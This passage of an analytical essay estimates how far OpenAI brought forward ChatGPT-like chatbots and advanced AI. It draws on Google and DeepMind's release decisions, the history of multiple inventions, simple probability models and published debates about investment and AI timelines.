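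Bard is the best evidence of how good Google's chatbot was, because the public could finally compare it with ChatGPT. It ran on a version of LaMDA, and after years of development and four months of emergency work it was still the weaker product. The comparison is a little unfair to Google, because OpenAI had improved ChatGPT since November and released GPT-4 a week before Bard, while Google had not yet put its stronger model, PaLM, into Bard. Pichai said it soon would. But if Google had already had a finished rival to ChatGPT, it would presumably have released that instead.

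Anthropic also released Claude in March. Claude had needed less work, and Anthropic had held it back for eight or nine months mostly by choice. At DeepMind, Hassabis considered releasing Sparrow in 2023 while urging caution, according to The Independent's *DeepMind’s AI chatbot can do things that ChatGPT cannot, CEO claims*, but the company never released it. Five months after ChatGPT's launch, he told Mallaby, "This is wartime".

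At the end of 2022, one rival had a comparable assistant, and Google was at least four months from a good one even when it put everything else aside. A participant in the LessWrong discussion guessed a six-month gap, which looks about right for how far behind the rivals were technically, but it doesn't account for how long they would have waited to release an assistant if nobody had forced them to hurry.

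### Whether Google was about to launch

At a conference in October 2025, Pichai said that in a different world Google would probably have released its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*. He added that the chatbot had not yet reached a level that people would have accepted from Google. Nemade, by contrast, believes Google would have held the technology back if OpenAI had not forced it to act.

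Both men have reasons to remember it as they do. Pichai has been accused of missing the most important product of the decade, and Nemade worked on a chatbot that Google refused to release. Pichai knew Google's plans in 2022, when Nemade was no longer on the team. But what Google's leaders said before ChatGPT came out supports Nemade. Four weeks before the launch, Zoubin Ghahramani, Google's vice president of research, told the Associated Press that "at this stage" Google would not let people produce text and images in bulk without controls. He did not think it would be responsible for Google to lead the way.

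Pichai's later account also makes a quick launch seem less likely. The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) reported him saying in April 2026 that LaMDA had not had enough RLHF and could still give dangerous or inconsistent answers. DeepMind had used RLHF on Sparrow before ChatGPT's release, so people within the same parent company knew the method. But DeepMind and Google's own AI lab worked separately, and Google merged them only after ChatGPT came out. Without pressure from ChatGPT, LaMDA's team might have taken a year or more to develop or borrow the method, and would then still have needed permission to release the result.

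Google might have launched a few search features with AI-written answers within months. It had been testing such features since early 2022 and could have shown some at its conference in May 2023, but they would not have amounted to a ChatGPT-like system.

### How long the labs might have waited

When ChatGPT came out, Google had had LaMDA for 18 months, DeepMind had had LMChat for about 12, and Anthropic had had Claude for about five. ChatGPT cut short the time that the labs kept these chatbots private, and nobody knows how much longer they would have waited, so averaging the figures would be misleading.

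We can still check which waiting times fit the evidence. Suppose each of the three labs has the same constant chance of releasing its chatbot each month, with an average wait of W months. Then the chance of no release in a combined 35 months of waiting is e^(−35/W), and the expected wait for the first release from any of the three is W/3.

| Average wait per lab | Chance of no release in 35 months | Expected wait for the first release |
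|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5% | 4 months |
| 2 years | 23% | 8 months |
| 3 years | 38% | 12 months |
| 5 years | 56% | 20 months |

If the average wait were a year or less, the labs' restraint would be surprising, so the expected delay is more likely to be at least eight months. Google owned DeepMind, so the two labs' decisions were not independent, which makes longer waits more likely. But the chatbots were getting better and the labs would have become more confident in them, so they might have released sooner. The calculation also leaves out companies that released quickly, such as Meta and Character.AI.

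### Google or a start-up

A start-up would probably have gone first. Suppose Google and DeepMind act as one cautious company with an average wait of three years, and a start-up with an equally good assistant waits one year on average. (These numbers are guesses.) The expected wait for the first release is then

1 / (1/36 + 1/12) = 9 months

The start-up is the first to release a chatbot in three cases out of four. Without it, the wait would be three years. The presence of one company with little to lose therefore affects the timing more than Google's caution does.

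Which start-ups would have existed depends on which part of OpenAI's history we remove. If OpenAI had built ChatGPT but kept it private, Anthropic would still have had Claude ready, and Character.AI's chatbot would already have been open to the public. Either company could have released a general assistant in 2023 without any new research. Some of OpenAI's staff might also have left to release one themselves.

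If OpenAI had never scaled GPT-2, Anthropic might not have been founded when it was, but De Freitas and Shazeer would still have been at Google with a chatbot they wanted to release. They were pushing for its release by 2020, and they left for a reason unrelated to OpenAI. Suleyman also left Google frustrated about LaMDA and co-founded Inflection AI, which released its own chatbot after ChatGPT. When a large company holds back something its staff believe in, some of them are likely to pursue it elsewhere.

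They would still have needed someone willing to fund training a model for a product that no one had sold before. Inflection eventually raised $1.5 billion, but most of it came after ChatGPT had shown investors what a chatbot could be worth. Character.AI started before ChatGPT, but more than a year after GPT-3 became public. Without GPT-3, Character.AI's founders might have had to begin with a smaller model, and a disappointing first product could have confirmed Google's doubts about releasing its own chatbot.

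## What other inventions suggest about replaceability

Sociologists have argued for more than a century about whether inventions depend on the particular people who make them. If somebody else is usually close to making the same invention, that is a reason to expect a short delay without OpenAI, even before considering Google's plans.

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Ogburn thought people invent by combining tools and ideas they inherit, so once the necessary pieces exist, somebody is bound to put them together. The psychologist Floyd Allport summarised part of the argument in *Social Change* (1924). Skeletons from before the last ice age look much like modern ones, so better brains can't explain why people now invent so much more.

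Robert Merton went further in a 1961 passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*. He proposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", and that the ones made only once are those that need explaining. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century scientist who left many of his discoveries unpublished. Others later made the same discoveries without knowing about his.

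In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) still recognizes genius. He describes a genius as someone whose discoveries others would eventually have made, but it would have taken a considerable number of less talented scientists.

The legal scholar Mark Lemley (2011), in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, applied the idea to famous inventions. He argues that two or more teams invent almost every significant technology at about the same time, because they share the same knowledge and respond to the same new demand or newly cheap material. Robert Noyce, who co-invented the integrated circuit, said that if his company hadn't done it, someone else would have "in the very near future". Lemley's examples include these:

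| Invention | Inventors | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray | None (they filed on the same day in 1876) |
| Human genome sequence | A public project and the company Celera | Under two months |
| Integrated circuit | Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce | A few months |
| Telescope | Six people | All in 1608 and 1609 |
| Computer | Konrad Zuse in Germany, then the ENIAC team in the US | Four years (1941 to 1945) |
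| Sewing machine | Walter Hunt, then Elias Howe | Ten years |
| Photocopier | Chester Carlson | Decades before anyone else |

Lemley treats the photocopier as a rare exception. Most of his other exceptions are accidents, such as Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin after mould contaminated a sample of bacteria.

### Why the short gaps may mislead

People who compile lists of multiple discoveries look for inventions with a known second inventor. This favours cases where the second inventor came soon after the first, because nobody can invent something independently once it is famous.

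Suppose rivals would have taken M years longer than the first inventor on average, with a constant chance of success at any time, and that everyone hears about the invention after one year. Then a second inventor gets onto the list only by succeeding within that year. The share of inventions with a second inventor is 1 − e^(−1/M), and for those inventions, the average gap between the two inventors is M − 1/(e^(1/M) − 1) years.

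| Average time a rival would have needed | Inventions with a second inventor | Average gap on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 63% | 5.0 months |
| 5 years | 18% | 5.8 months |

The gaps on the list are nearly the same, although the true delay is five times longer in the second row. What separates the two rows is how many inventions have no second inventor, and a list of multiples leaves those out. (Longer gaps do get onto real lists, but only when the later inventor hadn't heard of the earlier one.)

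Lemley's approach is better in this respect, because he starts from famous inventions and then looks for rivals, which he finds in nearly every case. But he chose the examples himself, and his critics dispute several of them. IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011) says he got the facts wrong about Edison, the Wright brothers, James Watt, Fleming and an early car patent. Another legal scholar, Lea Shaver, sided with Lemley, according to IPBiz's *More on the Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2016).

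Some of these disagreements are about what counts as the same invention. Ione's *Multiple Discovery* (1999) defines the term as two or more people independently, and often simultaneously, arriving at a similar theory or invention, which leaves a lot of room for judgment about what is similar. Bell and Gray filed on the same day, but Philipp Reis had built a transmitter that turned sound into electrical signals in 1860, so the gap for the telephone is either zero or sixteen years, depending on whether his device counts. Lemley says that Edison only found a better filament for a light bulb that others had already invented, but Edison looks harder to replace if the invention is a bulb good enough to sell widely.

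How replaceable ChatGPT looks also depends on how broadly the invention is defined. A historian who counted any fluent chatbot built on a large language model would put Google's Meena first and make ChatGPT one of half a dozen similar inventions within three years. If the invention is a capable general assistant that the public can use, ChatGPT had no predecessor, and its closest rivals came out after it had shown their makers that there was a market.

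An invention can also be bound to happen eventually and still be decades away. Cavendish worked out a version of what we now call Ohm's law in 1781, and Georg Ohm published the law 46 years later. Experimenters recorded images with static electricity in the 1780s, but Carlson didn't develop his photocopier until the late 1930s.

Merton himself warned that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody has identified well. Historians know who solved a problem, but usually not how many others tried and failed, so they can't tell how many people must work on it to make a solution likely within a given time. If funders cut that number to very few people, he wrote, the discovery might stop being inevitable for a while. This concern is serious for GPT-3 because only a handful of organisations could have paid for it.

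### What happens when a leading scientist dies

The closest thing to an experiment comes from biomedical research. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happened to research topics after a leading scientist died. Their sample was 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61.

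They took each paper that one of these scientists had led in the last five years of life, and used the search software of the medical database PubMed to find other papers on closely related topics. Each group of papers counted as a subfield, for a total of 3,076. For comparison, they found 31,142 subfields in which a similar scientist had not died. They matched the original papers by journal, year, number of authors and citations, and the scientists by age. They then measured the effect of a death by comparing the change in a subfield's output afterwards with the change in the matched subfields over the same period.

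After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the smaller percentage outweighs the larger one:

0.89 × 8.6% − 0.11 × 20.7% ≈ 5%

The direct estimate is that the total rose by 5.2%, which is small enough to be due to chance. The outsiders' contribution grew gradually, and five years after the death it fully offset the collaborators' decline.

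After the deaths, outsiders also wrote 38% more papers that ended up among the most cited 1%. Most of the extra papers came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before, and the rise was larger where the dead scientist had been more eminent. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. They doubt that the scientists who died had actively kept people out, because only three of the 452 had recently sat on the main government funding panels and only three had edited journals.

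This looks like strong evidence that even the best researchers are replaceable. A scientist's death also resembles the scenario in which OpenAI stops at GPT-2, because in both cases others can still use the published work. But there are several reasons not to apply the result directly to OpenAI.

The totals exclude the dead scientists' own papers, so they don't count the work those scientists would have done had they lived. The newcomers' overall output also didn't grow, because they wrote less about other topics. The subfield totals measure how much is published, not when a particular discovery is made. The newcomers worked on the subfield's main questions but drew on different and more recent ideas. Similarly, without GPT-3, Google might have published just as many good papers on language, but about sparse translation models or chatbots the size of Meena.

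Rival labs also lacked the outsiders' reason to enter the field. Nobody was avoiding large language models in 2019 for fear of challenging OpenAI, so removing OpenAI wouldn't have opened up the field in the same way.

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to fields that need expensive, specialised equipment, where they would expect insiders to take over. They also leave open whether the findings hold for industrial research. They checked the 10% of their subfields that relied most on clinical trials, which need a lot of money and organisation. The effects there were about the same size, but the sample was too small to conclude much from.

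### Where GPT-3 fits

In some ways GPT-3 resembles the telephone. The transformer design had been published, chips were getting cheaper, several companies were training larger and larger language models, and researchers outside OpenAI had published scaling curves. Under these conditions, Lemley would expect several inventors to arrive at the same thing at about the same time. But an individual could afford to build a telephone, unlike GPT-3, and many people were already trying to send speech along a wire.

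High cost doesn't always prevent multiple discovery. Two organisations sequenced the human genome within two months of each other, and ENIAC was expensive too. In both cases, though, somebody with money already wanted the result. The US Army needed ENIAC to calculate firing tables for artillery, and the two genome teams knew they were in a race. By contrast, nobody was asking for a language model with 175 billion parameters, and the labs that could have paid for one doubted it was worth the money.

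In that respect GPT-3 is more like the photocopier. Carlson knew that large companies' laboratories were working intensively on photographic chemistry, and he chose static electricity instead. Lemley cites a historian who thought Carlson might have dropped the idea if he had paid more attention to what was known in 1938. An unfashionable approach can evidently stay neglected for a long time, even when well-funded laboratories are working on the same problem.

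Carlson's case is only partly comparable. No one else had worked out how to do what he did, whereas Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all knew how to build a larger transformer and were doing so. The cost of training a model like GPT-3 was also falling every year. For both reasons, a delay of decades without OpenAI is not believable.

So GPT-3 belongs somewhere between an expensive invention that several groups were pursuing and a neglected one. Suppose there is a 70% chance that it was closer to the first kind, with a delay of about a year, and a 30% chance that it was closer to the photocopier, with a delay of about five years because of falling prices. The average is then

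0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2 years

These inputs are rough judgments, and the historical record is too patchy to improve them much. The average is well above the few months that separate the inventors in Lemley's closest races, almost entirely because it includes the chance that the other labs would not have pursued the idea.

This estimate covers only the base model, because lists of inventions seldom include the time a company takes to turn an invention into a product, which can add years. A researcher at 3M developed the adhesive for Post-it notes in 1968, and six years passed before a colleague thought of using it to keep a bookmark in place. Vladimir Zworykin built a cathode ray tube for television at Westinghouse, but the executives were unimpressed and told him to work on something else.

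## A combined estimate, worked through

A date for a public chatbot has to include the time a developer needs to tune its base model and the time it then waits before release. DeepMind is a convenient place to start, because it was the first rival to match GPT-3 when it finished Gopher in December 2020. Suppose OpenAI had published GPT-2 and the scaling laws but never built GPT-3. DeepMind's launch date would then have been

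December 2020 + s + u + r

where s is the time that GPT-3's example saved DeepMind, u is the time it needed to turn Gopher into a good assistant, and r is how long it would have kept that assistant private. ChatGPT came out 23 months after December 2020, so the delay in months is

D = s + u + r − 23

There is some evidence for s. Cottier estimated it at six months, with a range of 1 to 18, and Hassabis's doubts about language make a year more plausible. The other two inputs are assumptions. The twelve months for tuning roughly match the time between Gopher and LMChat, the chatbot that DeepMind never released, but outsiders don't know how good LMChat was. Nobody can measure the full release delay, because ChatGPT cut it short.

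### Three cases

| Case | s | u | r | Launch | Months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 12 | 0 | January 2022 | −10 |
| Middle | 6 | 12 | 12 | June 2023 | 7 |
| Slow | 18 | 12 | 36 | June 2026 | 43 |

In the fast case, DeepMind launches a ChatGPT-like system ten months before ChatGPT, without any help from GPT-3. This can't be right, because DeepMind did have that help and neither it nor Google had launched such a system by then. We can therefore rule out a release delay of zero for both companies.

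The middle case barely passes the same check. GPT-3 did exist, so s was zero, and DeepMind still had no public assistant 23 months after finishing Gopher. Tuning and waiting must therefore take at least 23 months together, and the middle case assumes 24. It implies that DeepMind would have launched its own chatbot in December 2022 if OpenAI had built GPT-3 but kept ChatGPT private.

There is little sign that DeepMind was about to release a public product. In early 2023 Hassabis said that Sparrow might have a private beta that year, according to The Independent, but a private beta would not count as a public product. Two months after ChatGPT's launch, Google would not confirm that it was working on a public chatbot, Fortune (2023) reported. So if GPT-3 saved DeepMind six months, a delay of seven months is close to the shortest that is consistent with DeepMind's record.

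We can use this to simplify the formula. Let x be the number of months after November 2022 that DeepMind would have taken to launch if OpenAI had only withheld ChatGPT. Then x = u + r − 23, and

D = s + x

The result no longer depends on whether DeepMind spent 2022 improving its chatbot or holding back a finished one. In the middle case x is 1, and in the slow case it is 25. The formula does assume that without GPT-3's example, DeepMind's whole programme would have run s months later, but the company would have been no slower at tuning and no more cautious.

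### Changing one input at a time

Starting from the middle case, with its delay of seven months, we can change each input while keeping the other two fixed:

| Input | Low value | Delay | High value | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time GPT-3 saved (s) | 1 | 2 | 18 | 19 |
| Tuning (u) | 6 | 1 | 21 | 16 |
| Release delay (r) | 0 | −5 | 36 | 31 |

The range for s comes from Cottier. The high value for tuning is the time from Gopher to Sparrow, and the low value is a guess at how long an experienced team would need if it hurried.

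An extra month in any input adds a month to the overall delay, so the release delay matters most only because we know the least about it. Varying it across its range changes the overall delay by 36 months, compared with 17 for s and 15 for tuning. Some release delays in that range contradict DeepMind's record. With 12 months of tuning, the release delay must be at least 11 months to match that record, which gives an overall delay of 6 to 31 months. That 25-month range is still the widest of the three.

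The release delay also has no natural upper limit. Jeff Dean has said that people inside Google did not think its chatbot was better than Google Search (IT之家, in its report on LMChat). Language models still make mistakes that a list of links does not, so a company that refused to release a chatbot until it was better than its own search engine could have waited many years.

### How a start-up changes the result

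The delay depends on whichever developer launches first, and that need not be DeepMind or Google. AI21 Labs had trained Jurassic-1, which was slightly larger than GPT-3, by August 2021. That was 15 months before ChatGPT, so for a start-up like AI21 the formula is

D = s + u + r − 15

Suppose it also needs 12 months for tuning but waits only three months before release. Assuming no wait would be too optimistic even for a start-up, since OpenAI nearly didn't release ChatGPT.

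With these inputs, u + r is 15 and the delay equals s. The value of s is probably larger for a start-up than for DeepMind. DeepMind could pay for a large model out of its existing budget, whereas a start-up had to persuade investors, and GPT-3 was the best argument it had. Values of 12, 24 and 48 months for s cover a wide range.

If DeepMind follows the slow case and the start-up takes 24 months, the delay falls from 43 months to 24. The next table gives the delay for each combination, using the middle case, the slow case and one halfway between them (s = 12, u = 12, r = 24) for Google and DeepMind.

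| Google or DeepMind alone | Start-up alone: 12 months | Start-up alone: 24 months | Start-up alone: 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 25 months | 12 | 24 | 25 |
| 43 months | 12 | 24 | 43 |

If all nine combinations are equally likely, the average delay is about 18 months and the median is 12. Only one of the nine combinations reaches three years.

Equal weights overweight the top row, which requires DeepMind to have been a month from launching. Without that row, the average is 23 months and the median 24. The table also treats the start-up's prospects as independent of the large labs' opinions, though investors would probably have heard about any doubts at DeepMind and Google. If fast cases always occur with fast, medium with medium and slow with slow, the possible delays are 7, 24 and 43 months, an average of about 25. The chance of a delay of at least three years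 then rises from 11% to 33%.

These weights are guesses, and readers can substitute their own. If OpenAI had stopped at GPT-2, most reasonable changes would keep the average between one and a half and two years. The comparison with other inventions is a reason to lean towards the longer end, because it put the base model 2.2 years late on average, which corresponds to s of about 19 months for DeepMind.

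### If nobody had founded OpenAI

Removing OpenAI altogether also removes GPT-2, the scaling-laws paper and OpenAI's early research on tuning language models with human feedback. Participants in a 2020 discussion of OpenAI's influence suggested a sensible baseline, in which OpenAI doesn't exist but its researchers do. We then need to add the time OpenAI's earlier work saved its rivals, and subtract the time its staff would have saved those rivals by working for them instead.

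None of these quantities has a good estimate. Google might have lost little without OpenAI's earlier papers, because it had the transformer and its own results from Meena. But no other lab had used scaling curves to justify a huge language model, and a year is a reasonable middle value for the resulting delay. Tuning might have taken another six months, since DeepMind would have had less experience with human feedback.

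Adding the same number of months to every developer's date adds that number to the average, so we can start from the 18 months in the table of nine combinations:

| Time saved by OpenAI's earlier work | Extra time for tuning | Time its staff would have saved rivals | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 months |
| 12 | 6 | 9 | 27 months |
| 12 | 6 | 0 | 36 months |
| 24 | 12 | 0 | 54 months |

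The extra tuning time might overlap with the longer wait for a base model, which would make the last two delays 30 and 42 months. But Google would have had less reason to hurry without competition from OpenAI or Anthropic.

The estimate of three to seven years therefore fits a world without OpenAI better than the narrower scenario for which the commenter made it.

### What the short and long estimates require

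The delay would have been less than a year if even one developer had been quick. If GPT-3 saved Google and DeepMind six months, one of them would need to have been less than six months from launching a good assistant in November 2022, without a public success to spur it. Alternatively, a start-up would need to have raised the money for a model like Jurassic-1 less than a year after AI21 did, without GPT-3 to show investors.

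A delay of at least three years requires every developer to be slow. If GPT-3 saved Google and DeepMind 18 months, the top of Cottier's range, both would have had to hold back until at least May 2024 in a world where GPT-3 existed but ChatGPT stayed private. Start-ups would also have had to lack a suitable base model until at least August 2024, assuming they needed 15 months to tune and release one. This is possible if the whole field shared a low opinion of scaling.

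The commenter's own forecasts imply that most of the delay would come in the stages before release. In the same 2023 comment, they gave a 50% chance that Google would release a competitor to ChatGPT before 2024 and a 90% chance before 2025, presumably meaning something better than Bard, which was already public. The 50% forecast corresponds to an x of about 13 months. A total delay of three years then requires an s of at least 23 months, and seven years requires 71. Even 23 months is outside Cottier's range. The forecasts assumed, however, that ChatGPT was already putting pressure on Google, so x would be larger without it, and the commenter's scenario also removes OpenAI's investment in RLHF. These differences could account for a delay of three years more easily than seven.

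The main objection to an estimate of seven years is that computing keeps getting cheaper. The final training run for a GPT-3 would cost $1 million or less by 2026, so a seven-year delay would require nearly everyone who could afford one to ignore the idea until the end of the decade. One participant in an online discussion argued that useful technologies can be neglected like this, citing solar power, which the participant said was abandoned for a couple of decades from the 1970s. But in 2019, several companies were building larger and larger language models.

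### Other published estimates

Published estimates of OpenAI's effect range from a few months to seven years, but they don't all measure the same delay. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, the most detailed alternative history, describes a speculative world without OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic. In that world, cloud companies quietly sell language models to other businesses, and the public learns about the technology in spring 2025, when it is already answering help-desk queries and writing procurement emails.

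| Source of the estimate | What changes | What we wait for | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sundar Pichai | OpenAI withholds ChatGPT | Google releases its chatbot | "A few months" |
| Participant on LessWrong | OpenAI withholds ChatGPT | Google and others release theirs | About 6 months |
| *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* | OpenAI withholds ChatGPT | People notice how good language models are | Probably until GPT-4, under 4 months |
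| Cottier | OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-3 or the scaling laws | Another lab discovers either one | 6 months (1 to 18) |
| Cottier | Compute follows its earlier trend | A model with GPT-3's compute | 11 months (5 to 17) |
| Commenter in 2020 | Labs scale step by step | They reach the size OpenAI reached in one jump | "A handful of years" at most |
| Commenter in 2023 | OpenAI neither scales GPT-2 nor invests in RLHF | ChatGPT-like capabilities | 3 to 7 years |
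| *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* | No OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic | The public learns about language models | About 2.5 years |

Much of the disagreement comes from these differences. The estimates of a few months are for x, the delay in a world with GPT-3, while Cottier's six months is for s, how much GPT-3 sped up DeepMind and Google, so we can add them. If x and s are both six months, the delay in a world without GPT-3 is a year. If s is a year instead, the delay is 18 months, the same as the average of the nine combinations.

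The alternative history removes more than any other row, yet its delay is shorter than the commenter's three years. But its milestone is easier to reach. The story's early models are raw text generators, and companies see little point in paying for human feedback, so a ChatGPT-like system would probably come later than 2025. The writer also says the story isn't evidence.

The smallest published figure is for one person's effect on the arrival of powerful AI, rather than OpenAI's effect on the arrival of a chatbot. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano made a "wild" guess that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent. Three tenths of a percent of four years is about four days, which matches his guess that he brought powerful AI forward by "a few days". This is compatible with OpenAI as a whole having brought ChatGPT forward by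 years.

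## Whether an earlier chatbot means earlier advanced AI

If OpenAI brought ChatGPT-like systems forward by a year and a half or more, it may also have brought forward AI that matches human experts in most fields, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). But an earlier chatbot does not necessarily mean earlier AGI, because AGI also depends on trends that would continue without a popular chatbot, such as the falling price of chips.

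### Two models of AI progress

The commenter on *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* who estimated three to seven years thought the effect on AGI depended on what limits progress. If the limit is compute, labs know roughly what to build and are waiting until they can afford enough computing, so an early chatbot hardly changes the date of AGI. If the limit is insight, AGI requires a series of ideas and expensive bets, each building on the last. Delaying GPT-3 and ChatGPT would then delay everything after them, provided they were necessary steps.

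If AGI arrives in 2030, and ChatGPT-like systems would have come two years later without OpenAI, then AGI without OpenAI would still arrive in 2030 in the compute-limited model, but in 2032 in the insight-limited one.

Some people think advanced AI could arrive earlier by a larger margin than the chatbot did. In a 2023 debate about AI companies, one participant argued that an early product also brings in money and talent early, and gives researchers AI tools that speed up their own work. Another replied that all of this would have happened later anyway, and that moving a set of events forward by three months doesn't obviously move the outcome by more than three months. I think the reply is right unless the early start also shortens later steps.

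The compute-limited model has a complication, which is that a company can get more computing by spending more as well as by waiting. If chips improve by 49% a year, doubling the budget is worth

ln(2) / ln(1.49) ≈ 1.7 years

of waiting. So ChatGPT could have brought AGI much closer without contributing any ideas, if it persuaded companies to spend a lot more.

### The argument over $10 billion

Paul Christiano and a critic he calls Oliver argued about this in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in early 2023. Oliver thought ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, mainly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano found this "totally unreasonable" and asked how much investment there was in total.

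The critic guessed that investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, including what large companies spent internally. Investment might vary by about 50% between years, and half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, might depend on which products succeeded. ChatGPT would have to account for 8% to 20% of that amount to have added $10 billion. The critic thought this share was about right, but had started from the $10 billion and worked backwards.

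Christiano had not realised that the critic was counting so broadly. He accepted a rise of 2–5% and guessed that it would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that the ChatGPT release brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, reasoning that the investment ChatGPT attracted would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment, with perhaps three to five times the effect per dollar. The critic also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies.

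Christiano didn't show how he got from percentages to weeks, but we can reconstruct a calculation that gives similar results. Suppose the resources behind AI progress grow by a factor of G each year, and ChatGPT permanently raises them by a fraction x. Without ChatGPT, they would reach any given level later by

ln(1 + x) / ln(G) years

Christiano's figures fit a G of about three. Growth may have been faster, since the earlier growth estimates for spending, chips and training methods multiply to 3.5 × 1.49 × 3 ≈ 16.

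| Permanent rise in resources | AGI earlier by, if G = 3 | AGI earlier by, if G = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.9 weeks | 0.4 weeks |
| 5% | 2.3 weeks | 0.9 weeks |
| 25% | 11 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 100% | 33 weeks | 13 weeks |

With a G of three, the critic's 8 to 16 weeks would require a permanent rise of 18% to 40%.

By the simplest calculation, a rise lasting one year amounts to 2–5% of a year, or 1.0 to 2.6 weeks. Companies get less progress from each extra dollar when they spend more at once, so Christiano's figure of less than a week is reasonable.

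### What companies have spent since

Another commenter thought the critic's total was far too high and suggested $50 billion for four big technology companies combined. The commenter reasoned that if each company invested $50 billion, and each new employee cost $900,000 a year including equipment, each company would have to hire about 55,000 people.

The critic's estimate of $10 billion for ChatGPT's effect across the whole industry looks too low if we count data centres. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported capital spending of about $32 billion in 2023 and more than $52 billion in 2024, an increase of about twice that estimate. Not all of this money was for AI, and ChatGPT explains only part of the increase. But if it explains even a modest part at several such companies, $10 billion was too low.

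Christiano also doubted that ChatGPT's reception had added $10 billion to OpenAI's valuation. Criddle (2026), in *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, reported that by February 2026 OpenAI was a $500 billion company and was putting ChatGPT ahead of long-term research. ChatGPT's popularity very likely accounted for at least $10 billion, or 2%, of that value.

These sums are still compatible with his estimate of one to four weeks. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he argued that people should ask how much spending ChatGPT moved forward, and by how long. Since he expected people to notice language models by GPT-4's release at the latest, withholding ChatGPT would have delayed the spending by only a few months.

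His estimate therefore applies to a world in which OpenAI still releases GPT-4 on schedule. If OpenAI had never built GPT-3, the rush to invest might have started years later, and the effect on when AGI arrives could be much larger than a few weeks.

### Catching up from a later start

Christiano also argued that avoiding work that makes AI more useful creates an overhang, where AI could suddenly improve because people have not been using what is already possible. Investors would underestimate AI for longer, then spend heavily once they realised their mistake. They could increase spending faster because they would start from a smaller budget, and chips would be cheaper by then. He thought this catching up would cancel most of the delay.

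We can estimate how much it would cancel. Suppose the first popular chatbot comes 24 months late. Some sources of progress wait for it, and the rest carry on as before. If everything then grows at the rates that produced the factor of 16, the share of the delay that reaches AGI is

f = ln(growth from sources that wait) / ln(16)

If the growth in spending waits and the other sources don't, f is ln(3.5)/ln(16), or about 45%.

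| What waits for the chatbot | Share of the delay that reaches AGI | Delay to AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | None |
| Only the extra growth in spending | 14% | 3 months |
| All growth in spending | 45% | 11 months |
| Growth in spending and better methods | 85% | 20 months |
| Everything | 100% | 24 months |

The first row is the simplest compute-limited model, and the last is the insight-limited model. In the second row, spending grows by a factor of 2.4 a year before the chatbot and 3.5 a year afterwards. These figures come from two estimates for different periods, so the row is only illustrative.

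The delay could be shorter than the table suggests. A late starter might increase its spending faster than companies did after ChatGPT, because it would have a smaller budget and better chips. If, in both worlds, companies would reach their spending limit before AGI arrives, the late start in spending would stop mattering.

The delay could also be longer. Chip makers might improve AI chips more slowly without the demand from chatbots, and a company in a hurry would still have to wait for new data centres and power supplies.

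In another 2023 discussion, a participant guessed that even a ten-year head start in work aimed at AGI would bring AGI forward by less than four years. The participant reasoned that video games and other industries would have kept improving chips anyway, and that more people would have tried large models as the price fell. In the participant's view, a later start would fail to catch up only if much of AI progress came from ideas that had to come one after another, whereas deep learning looked more like trying many things on better hardware.

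### What progress has depended on recently

Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research head, argues in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that AGI depends on transformers, scaled-up pre-training and reasoning, all of which already exist. If he is right, the remaining progress mostly requires developing known ideas, which is closer to the compute-limited model.

But OpenAI led the way on two of McGrew's three foundations, so his view doesn't imply that AGI would have come just as soon without the company. Reasoning models also need a strong base model, so slower scaling would probably have delayed them. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, about 22 months after ChatGPT.

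However, DeepSeek was not far from the same idea, and it matched o1-preview within about two months. If base models had come two years later, researchers could have worked on reasoning with smaller models in the meantime, and the gap between the first chatbot and the first reasoning model might have been much shorter than the actual 22 months.

Some large improvements have needed neither a new base model nor much time. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on a test made up of puzzle games, even though it had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. Its score tripled when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and compress the record of a long session. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol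 completed all six levels with these changes.

This suggests that ideas still matter a great deal, but labs can find some of them quickly once they have a strong model. The middle rows of the table therefore seem more realistic than either extreme. The 85% row is too pessimistic. It would be right if most research on better methods had to wait for the chatbot boom, but Google, DeepMind and others were already improving language models before ChatGPT.

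### Whether OpenAI delayed AGI

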